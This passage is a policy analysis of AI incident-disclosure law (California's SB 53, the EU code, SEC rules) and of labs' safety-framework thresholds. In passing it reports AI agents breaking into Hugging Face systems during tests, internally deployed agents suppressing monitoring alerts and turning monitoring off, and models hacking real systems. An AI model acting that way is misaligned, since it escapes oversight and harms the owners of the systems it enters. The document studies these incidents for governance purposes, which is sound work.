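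The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. It might instead count violations by, for example, the number of people misled. Either way, the orders Bonta wants could matter more than the penalties, because they would require OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

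### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission has published no findings on whether OpenAI reported the break-in or should have.

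OpenAI's best defense may be that the act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reports that some lawyers believe this exemption covers the tests. If it doesn't, the break-in looks like the kind of cyberattack that the code requires companies to report within five days.

There are two good arguments against the exemption. OpenAI said the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. The act also requires companies to address systemic risks from a model's development, and that requirement would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption is harder to dispute for the pre-release model, because it seems to have been written for that stage.

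OpenAI could also argue that the break-in caused none of the four harms in the act's definition of a serious incident, which doesn't mention cyberattacks. The Commission could respond that access to customers' data may have breached their fundamental rights, or that the company accepted the code's deadline for reporting cyberattacks when it signed.

The possible penalties are much larger than in California. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. It is unclear whether the Commission could use this power for an attack in July, even though the reporting duty had applied for almost a year by then.

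### No stated probability

None of these laws specifies how likely a catastrophe must be. SB 53's "foreseeable and material" could be read to exclude remote risks, but it sets no minimum probability. If one model has a 5% yearly chance of killing 60 people and another has a 0.1% yearly chance of killing 10 million, the expected deaths per year are 3 for the first and 10,000 for the second. A lab that treated anything below 1% as immaterial would assess the first risk and ignore the second.

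Lawmakers had good reason to avoid a numerical threshold, since nobody can reliably measure such probabilities. A minimum of 0.1% would also encourage labs to produce estimates just below it. But without a number, two labs with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions and both claim to comply.

The EU code goes somewhat further, requiring companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words. They must also explain in advance how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can question their reasoning, but the code doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

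### Triggers that wait for harm

Three of SB 53's four incident triggers require actual harm. This requirement makes them easy to apply and protects the state from a flood of minor reports, since labs run huge numbers of tests and agents often misbehave in them. But it also excludes near misses, which are the most useful warnings of a catastrophe.

Earlier bills had triggers that did not require harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Examples included a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The break-in would probably have qualified. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar trigger. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that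 it would have covered the break-in.

More than 80 losses of control at one company is also a manageable number. If five labs each had that many in a year, the state would receive about eight reports a week. The difficulty would be telling serious incidents from trivial ones, and a short initial report could help.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked the state in August to strengthen it. A broader disclosure duty would disadvantage OpenAI less if it also applied to competitors, which might otherwise look safer simply because they disclosed less.

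### Labs as judges of their own incidents

The lab usually decides whether an incident qualifies, and most of the evidence is available only to the lab. The fourth SB 53 trigger depends heavily on this judgment. Boone notes that in October 2026 OpenAI said its internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Since this happened outside an evaluation, it looks closer to meeting the trigger than the Hugging Face attack does. But outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because such reports are confidential.

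At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance with the law's publication requirements is easier to check. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so breaking a promise can violate the law, which also gives labs a reason to promise less.

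The law provides some checks on a lab's judgment. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the law protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general. However, outsiders rarely see a failed test, and the protection doesn't cover every engineer who might notice one.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53's basic approach, in which companies produce evidence about their risks and the government verifies it. The companies have most of the expertise, and detailed rules written too early could lock in bad practices. But the report concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so weaknesses in California's approach may spread.

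California has begun adding outside checks. Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. On November 18, the state also published recommendations for broader incident reporting and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

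Three federal proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) would rely less on labs to report their own incidents. None had passed as of December 4. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which would not have caught the Hugging Face attack if the model responsible was still in testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a failed test without waiting for the lab to decide it was serious enough to report.

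## Thresholds in the labs' own safety frameworks

The safety laws in California and the EU require labs to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but mostly let the labs choose them. Labs do this in their safety frameworks, which are older than the laws. Anthropic piloted the first one in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR.

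### From a feared harm to a published report

The frameworks differ in vocabulary, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. The lab describes a threat model, a plausible path by which its AI could contribute to a disaster.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the ability a model would need for that path to become realistic.
3. It runs evaluations, which are tests of that ability.
4. It judges whether the model has reached the threshold, or whether it can't rule this out.
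5. If the answer is yes, it adds safeguards.
6. It publishes a report on the tests, the judgment and the safeguards.

A lab can miss or omit a danger at any step. If nobody at the lab has described a threat model, the lab has no reason to run the corresponding test, and so has no result to report.

In the fourth step, a lab that can't show its model is safely below a threshold may have to act as if the model had crossed it. Item 303 has a similar rule for managers who can't decide whether an event is reasonably likely.

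### A biological-weapons threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The threat model is a person or small group that wants to cause mass casualties with a known weapon but lacks the expertise.

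Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, for this ability. The company ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on a public set of biology questions.

Anthropic made the judgment in May 2025 with its next major model, Claude Opus 4. The model's scores had improved so much that the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help novices build weapons. Anthropic had not found that it would, but activated a stronger set of safeguards as a precaution. These include classifiers (programs that block dangerous answers), access controls, and tighter security against theft of the model.

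Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and called the risk very low. In August it corrected that rating to low because it had discovered that some of the safeguards had not been running.

Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a software setting turned off the biological classifiers for this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, along with the logging that would have revealed the problem. About 50,000 people had access. Many of the vendors that hired them did not screen applicants well enough to stop even the unskilled attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

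Anthropic then used another model to search the contractors' side of the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

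Anthropic published this failure in some detail, which counts in favor of the frameworks. The company knew of no injury, so the parts of SB 53 that apply only once harm has occurred would not have required a report. But the public learned of the failure about four months after the gap closed. Under its policy, Anthropic generally reports changes and lapses in its safeguards in the next Risk Report, so it had no duty to announce this one sooner.

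Anthropic had also treated the capability threshold as met since May 2025. It was mistaken about its safeguards, which a capability threshold doesn't measure.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic has rewritten its policy often. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has changed less. In May 2026 the company added a second document explaining how it meets the new laws, but OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025.

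| | Anthropic (3.4) | OpenAI (2) | Google DeepMind (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm it aims to prevent | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence; no general figure | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Severe harm"; no figure |
| Areas with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
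| What it reports | Risk Reports on its models and safeguards, and some analyses of single models | Test results and the reasons for releasing a model | Information for governments about certain serious risks |
| When | Every three to six months, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds | With each major release | No fixed schedule |
| What it may withhold | Material it must or may protect for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, among others | Details that could harm safety or reveal intellectual property | Confidential and proprietary information |
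| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

The labs' definitions of severe harm require much more harm than the legal ones do. A biological attack that killed 500 people would far exceed the 50 casualties in SB 53 but fall short of OpenAI's "thousands". Anthropic states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles statutory definitions separately. It comes closest to giving a figure in a footnote about new kinds of weapons, where it sets the standard as an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

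In practice, these definitions mainly determine which threat models a lab considers. Rather than estimate casualties after each test, lab staff decide whether the model provides "significant" or "meaningful" help, which leaves considerable room for judgment.

The labs measure the help a model gives against a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. This limits the labs' discretion, because a lab can't argue that its model is below the threshold on the grounds that a terrorist could get the same help from a competitor.

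When deciding what to do, Anthropic may justify continuing partly on the grounds that other companies' models are just as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the board's members. The report must still state the risk in absolute terms. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it has promised to acknowledge the change publicly.

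### A "material risk to overall public safety"

Under its framework, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level (the company's term for a capability threshold) and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The framework does not attach a number to "material".

Google DeepMind defines critical levels as the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, so "material" could cover every model that has reached one without adequate safeguards. On this reading, though, the word adds nothing to "unmitigated".

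It could also refer to the amount of expected harm. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold covers models whose help would lead to additional "expected harm at severe scale". This resembles the American probability-magnitude test, except that the company gives no figure for likelihood or size. One executive could call a 0.1% yearly chance of 10 million deaths material because of the number of deaths, while another could dismiss it because the probability is low.

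A more workable reading would copy the *TSC* test and replace the investor with a government official. Information would be material if a reasonable official would consider it important in deciding what to do. Some of the official's options take little effort, such as asking other labs to run the same evaluation, so even an unlikely danger could qualify. Google DeepMind would still have to guess what officials want to know, and its guess would be hard to challenge because officials wouldn't have the information.

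"Unmitigated" may limit the promise more than "material" does. A safeguard that stops most misuse arguably mitigates the risk, even if the remaining danger is large. The phrase "overall public safety" also seems to exclude an attack on a single company like Hugging Face. Since the lab only "aims" to share the information, it would be hard to show that it had broken the promise.

The other two labs use the term no more precisely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026, covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", wording that echoes SB 53. Anthropic promises to notify its board if an employee's report of a policy violation proves correct and involves "a material safety risk". It can choose whether to tell the public as well.

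### Why labs measure capability instead of probability

A rough formula shows what a lab can and can't test. Let N be the number of groups that would try to use a model for a biological attack in a year, a the share of them that get its help despite the safeguards, and u the amount by which that help raises each group's chance of success. For small values, the model adds approximately this much to the yearly probability of an attack:

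N × a × u

A lab can estimate u by giving novices laboratory tasks with and without the model. It can get some idea of a by paying people to try to defeat its safeguards. It has almost no way to measure N, because very few groups have attempted such an attack. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Groups that try (N) | Share that get help (a) | Added chance of success (u) | Added yearly probability |
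|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 100% | 1% | 2% |

The first row gives the best argument for capability thresholds. If the model gives no help, the added probability is zero, and the lab doesn't need to know how many terrorists there are. With this in mind, Google DeepMind defines each threshold as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause the harm.

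Once the model can help, a capability test is much less informative. The last three rows have the same u, so the test would produce the same result for each, but the probability varies by a factor of 20. The last row assumes the safeguards fail for everyone. Anthropic's gap was narrower because it affected contractors and not the general public.

Labs are also finding capabilities harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The Next Web reports that by August the company's clearest tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to detect further improvement. Capability thresholds are therefore losing some of their advantage over probabilities as models get closer to crossing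 the thresholds.

### Dangers without a threshold

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring measurability makes sense because a threshold that nobody can test is of little use, but it leaves no threshold for severe dangers that nobody knows how to measure, and these may need the most attention.

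OpenAI's 2023 framework had a threshold for models persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest. The company dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unconvincing and accepted only that society would have to provide part of the answer. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, so the same test result could require action at one lab and not at the other.

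Anthropic's thresholds do not include cyberattacks, though an earlier version of its policy listed cyber operations among the risks it covered. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks a lab has to address cyberattacks in practice.

Recent events support him. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests. In November, the company delayed a new model by six weeks because, without better safeguards, the model was more likely to facilitate misuse or take unauthorized actions such as hacking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company could extend the delay in January.

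The omission is partial. Anthropic raised its August rating for misalignment from very low to low because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. So a lab can report a hacking incident under another heading, but readers have to know where to look, and the report may include little about criminals who use the model for ordinary attacks.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. According to The Next Web, the August report concludes that Anthropic's models do not meet the new threshold but may provide significant help, which means they might well have met the old one.

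Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better. This is plausible, because many tools could help a well-funded weapons team somewhat, while very few could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists in the field. But when a lab changes a threshold just as its models approach it, an outsider can't easily tell whether the lab is correcting the threshold or merely relaxing it.

The threshold for automated AI research also changed, in April and again in July. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a normal year's progress is a factor of 9, and a year's progress at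 double the pace is a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". To apply it, the company must estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, which it cannot measure by testing a model.

Despite these revisions, Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the announcement appeared in an amendment to the company's prospectus. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible,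 but a customer who read only the system card would have missed the more important one.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the announcement, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

If a lab could never revise its thresholds, it would have to keep applying a test even after learning it was badly designed, and would probably start to ignore it. Anthropic at least publishes a log of its changes. A better safeguard would be to report results under both the old and new wording for about a year, so readers could see whether the revision changed the result.

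### Ratings without a level of risk

Many reports don't say how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance capabilities beyond the company's best existing model. A reader who doesn't know how risky the existing model is learns only that the new one is probably no worse.

Anthropic's Risk Reports go further and assign ratings, but the ratings are imprecise words rather than probabilities. In August, Anthropic changed its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" to reflect uncertainty, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff had disagreed about the decision. Defining "very low" as less than a 0.1% chance a year, for example, would have given them something specific to argue about, though not necessarily a reliable way to settle it.

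The ratings matter more when a lab no longer promises to stop at a given level of risk, because readers then depend more on what it discloses about that risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophes unless safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 rewrite replaced this promise with company plans, recommendations for the whole industry, and regular reports. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the reports and the honesty about what one company can promise, but worries that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

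### How the frameworks score against other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion.

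| Area | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The second row matters most for disclosure because it covers how a company decides what level of risk is too high. Even a framework combining the best parts of all twelve would score only 39% on this row. No company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

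Governance has the largest gap between typical and best practice, which suggests that companies could improve it without waiting for new science. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold them accountable. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

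The scores have limits. The researchers assessed only written commitments, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. They work at SaferAI, and one of them was the lead author of the 2025 paper that the benchmark came from. A young industry will also look bad beside nuclear power. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, which added regular Risk Reports but weakened some commitments, so Anthropic's score today could be higher or lower.

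### What outside evaluators may publish

Anthropic's policy contains a test similar to the reasonable-investor test. A Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted" if the public version omits information "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the overall risk, so that readers couldn't tell whether they agreed with the conclusions. This is nearly the wording of *TSC*, with a safety researcher in place of the shareholder.

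The definition requires an outside review if the report also covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but it doesn't force Anthropic to publish the missing information. Because the November announcement was about expected progress and not a particular model, Anthropic could argue that the requirement does not apply yet. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but it did not request one for the August report.

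Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report with very few redactions and have about 30 days to comment publicly. They can't reveal confidential information, but they must say whether any redaction is "material" to their disagreements with the company. Readers may therefore learn that important information was redacted, but not what it was.

METR's reviews show that outside evaluators can check a lab's risk conclusions against non-public evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) used such evidence and found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) also published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that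 Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

Other labs have accepted some outside scrutiny. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies did not redact anything important to its conclusions.

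Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Johnson reports that SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also have evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's other evaluators generally have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR.

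OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions. Readers can learn of a redaction if the evaluator is free to mention it, but they may never learn of a question the evaluator wasn't allowed to ask. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation excluded how well its safeguards had worked, which many readers would have considered the main question. Evaluators also need the lab's cooperation for their next project, so they have some reason to avoid disputing the terms.

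Ordinary redaction can also keep an incident out of the public record. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model check the August report against internal messages and documents. The model's review described the report as largely faithful but objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but did not restore the incident.

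Outside reviews also take time. METR's November review covered models as they stood on July 15, almost four months earlier. Four days after the review appeared, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2.

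## Proposals for a threshold suited to catastrophic AI risk

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion finds that its new model could help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. Of the experts it consults, the least worried thinks the model adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of such an attack, and the most worried thinks it adds 1 percentage point. The expected toll is therefore between 10 and 1,000 deaths a year. If an attack would destroy the lab, its shareholders' expected loss is between $100 million and $10 billion a year. That is at most 1% of the company's value, so a 5% cut-off would not require the lab to disclose the risk even if the most worried expert were right.

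Each part of the threshold could change: what triggers a report to investors, which harms count, how much probability matters, and who receives the information. Few proposals include wording that a regulator could adopt. Rules labeled "author's wording" do not appear in that form in any source.

### A current report for AI incidents

The most developed proposal for disclosure to investors copies a rule on cyberattacks. Since 2023, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the SEC's form for current reports, has required listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. Within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, a company must report the incident's nature, scope and timing, and the actual or likely impact on the company. If it doesn't know all of this yet, it amends the report later. A companion rule, Item 106 of Regulation S-K, requires a yearly description of how the company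 manages cyber risks and how its board oversees them.

The deadline runs from the company's decision that an incident is material, so a company could gain time by delaying that decision. The rule therefore requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Skadden (2023) notes that, according to the SEC, following normal internal practices is enough to show good faith. Item 1.05 sped up disclosure but kept the existing test of materiality, which the SEC took from *TSC*, *Basic* and *Matrixx*.

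In May 2025, five banking groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, according to LexBlog. The same groups also object to Item 106, as SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) shows. Item 1.05 was still in force in June 2026, when *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reported on their campaign. The SEC's continuing review of Regulation S-K gives the groups another chance to succeed, at least against Item 106.

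Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose a similar item for AI. They work at the Social Science Research Council, an American research nonprofit. Their rule amounts to this:

> A listed company must file a current report if an AI system's failure, or a change to the system, materially affects the company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results.

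Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. They also propose adding a section on AI to the annual report, and the SEC's advisory committee made a similar recommendation two months later.

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 current reports about AI that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. They used an AI model to classify the tone of those with enough text, and it rated two-thirds as positive. Most of the reports announced deals or financial results, and few mentioned safety. Companies seem to use current reports mainly for good news about AI, and a dedicated item would at least give them a clear place for bad news.

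It would not cover the attack capability, however. Strauss and colleagues reject "abstract AI capability" as a trigger, and in the example nothing has happened to the business yet. If the lab delayed the model to add safeguards, it might tell investors about the lost revenue. The proposed guidance comes a little closer, because companies would watch for warning signs such as a jump in how often users defeat a model's safeguards, but such a jump would only prompt the company's lawyers to consider whether investors need to know.

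A small change would bring the capability in:

> A listed lab must file a current report within four business days of concluding that a model has reached a mass-casualty threshold in its safety framework, whether or not investors would consider this important. (Author's wording)

This rule makes the experts' disagreement about probability irrelevant, but it also gives labs a reason to set their thresholds higher. The SEC objected to the climate rule and probably wouldn't adopt this one, so Congress would have to write the requirement into law, as it did for mine safety.

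Existing law may still produce some disclosure. In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). Such a review can catch misleading statements about safety more easily than failures to disclose dangerous test results.

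### Keeping dangerous details out

Many businesses warned the SEC that the cyber rule would help criminals. A report filed during an attack could tip off the attacker, and other hackers could learn of a weakness that many companies share. The SEC responded by narrowing the rule, dropping a proposed requirement to say whether the company had fixed the problem. It had already said that companies need not publish technical details that would hinder their response.

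It also allows a company to delay disclosure, at first for up to 30 days, if the Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Under Department of Justice guidance (2023), a company requests a delay by contacting the FBI and briefly explaining why disclosure would be dangerous.

Delaying disclosure suits a software flaw better than a dangerous AI capability. A company may fix the flaw within a month, but a model that can help with a weapon remains dangerous for as long as people can get around its safeguards. If someone has stolen or published the model's weights, the danger may never end. It makes more sense for a lab to publish the finding promptly and withhold the details. It can report that its model gives significant help with biological weapons without naming the pathogen or the questions that testers used. Anthropic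 did roughly this in 2025, when it announced that it couldn't rule out such help from Claude Opus 4.

Terrorists can learn which model to try from even a bare announcement. That risk is small if the safeguards work, and if they don't, the lab probably shouldn't be offering the model.

### A second prospectus for the public

Chakravorti proposes keeping the investors' document as it is and adding a "Public Risk Statement" that would describe the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti bases the idea on the company's duties as a public benefit corporation, and complains that its reporting on those duties so far describes efforts rather than results.

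The statement would draw partly on a register of AI risks that Chakravorti compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register ranks its 103 entries by severity and records who was harmed. Harms missing from the prospectus include a fraud algorithm wrongly flagging people in the Netherlands and a Polish doctor losing skills through reliance on AI. The statement would also have to explain who checks an AI system's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

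These are mostly harms that have already occurred, and Chakravorti gives no test for deciding which future harms belong in the statement. One possible test adapts *TSC*:

> A lab must disclose a risk if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person exposed to it would consider it important. (Author's wording)

The attack capability easily passes this test, since most people would want to know about a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, and probably about a 0.01% chance too. But almost everything else also passes, from biased hiring tools to the electricity use of data centers, because someone exposed to each would consider it important. The test settles whose losses count but does little to separate catastrophes from ordinary harms.

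A second document would also create legal risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A voluntary Public Risk Statement would give a lab's opponents more to use, so the lab would probably keep it vague unless the law required specific facts.

### Turning public harm into a company cost

Regulators could instead leave the investor test as it is and make harm to the public more expensive for companies. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities do this through fines. Safety institutes test models but can't issue fines, whereas Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can already fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

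A fine after the attack would change little for investors, because in the example the attack already destroys the company. A fine for weak safeguards, payable even if nobody is hurt, would work better:

> A regulator may fine a lab up to 10% of its yearly revenue for failing to take reasonable precautions against mass-casualty misuse, whether or not an attack occurs. (Author's wording)

If the lab earns $68 billion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the maximum fine is $6.8 billion. A lab with poor safeguards and a 50% chance of paying it faces an expected loss of $3.4 billion, compared with only $1 billion from the attack if the attack's probability is 0.1%. The expected fine is still 0.34% of the company's value, well below 5%, but managers could hardly call a 50% chance remote. The resulting disclosure would mainly be about the regulator, though, and investors might learn little about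 the attack.

Courts can impose costs too. Kierans and colleagues note that American negligence law can require more than an industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio, even though most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A lab that skipped a cheap and effective safeguard might be found negligent for the same reason. Kierans and colleagues also note that nuclear operators can be liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would weaken a lab's defense that a terrorist, not the lab, caused the deaths.

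Heavier liability could discourage labs from looking for danger. A lab that never tests its model can say it didn't know, and it avoids creating documents that victims' lawyers could later use. During the debate over the cyber rule, a technology trade group similarly expected companies to share less information about threats, because someone could later use it to question their disclosure decisions.

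Kierans and colleagues reply that good records reduce the liability of responsible developers. The tugboat case supports them, since failing to take an obvious precaution can itself be negligent, and testing a frontier model is an obvious precaution. However, this helps only if victims can discover which tests the lab skipped. Partial protection for reports would strengthen the incentive:

> A court may not treat a lab's timely safety report as proof of negligence by itself, but the protection does not cover findings that the lab concealed. (Author's wording)

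Aviation has a similar arrangement. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Kierans and colleagues suggest a larger bargain, modeled on nuclear law, in which a cap on liability would encourage labs to accept demanding documentation rules and federal certification. The danger is that the cap would apply even if the documentation were poor.

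### A severity floor

The previous proposals leave the weight of probability mostly unchanged. A severity floor would reverse the burden of proof for the worst harms:

> If tests or other evidence show a plausible way for a model to contribute to more than 50 deaths in one incident, the lab must disclose the risk unless it can show that the model adds less than 1 in a million a year to the probability. (Author's wording)

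The figure of 50 comes from SB 53, and 1 in a million is one possible definition of negligible. Under that definition, the lab would have to disclose the attack capability, since even the lowest expert estimate, 0.01%, is 100 times too high. The result would be the same if the law defined negligible as 0.1%. Some experts put the risk below that line, but the lab could hardly show that the risk was negligible when a respected expert estimated it at 1%. Uncertainty therefore favors disclosure under this threshold, whereas it tends to favor silence under the investor tests.

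The European rule that severity takes precedence for human rights harms has a similar effect. A floor would add a numerical severity threshold and a defined exemption, so a lab would know what it had to prove.

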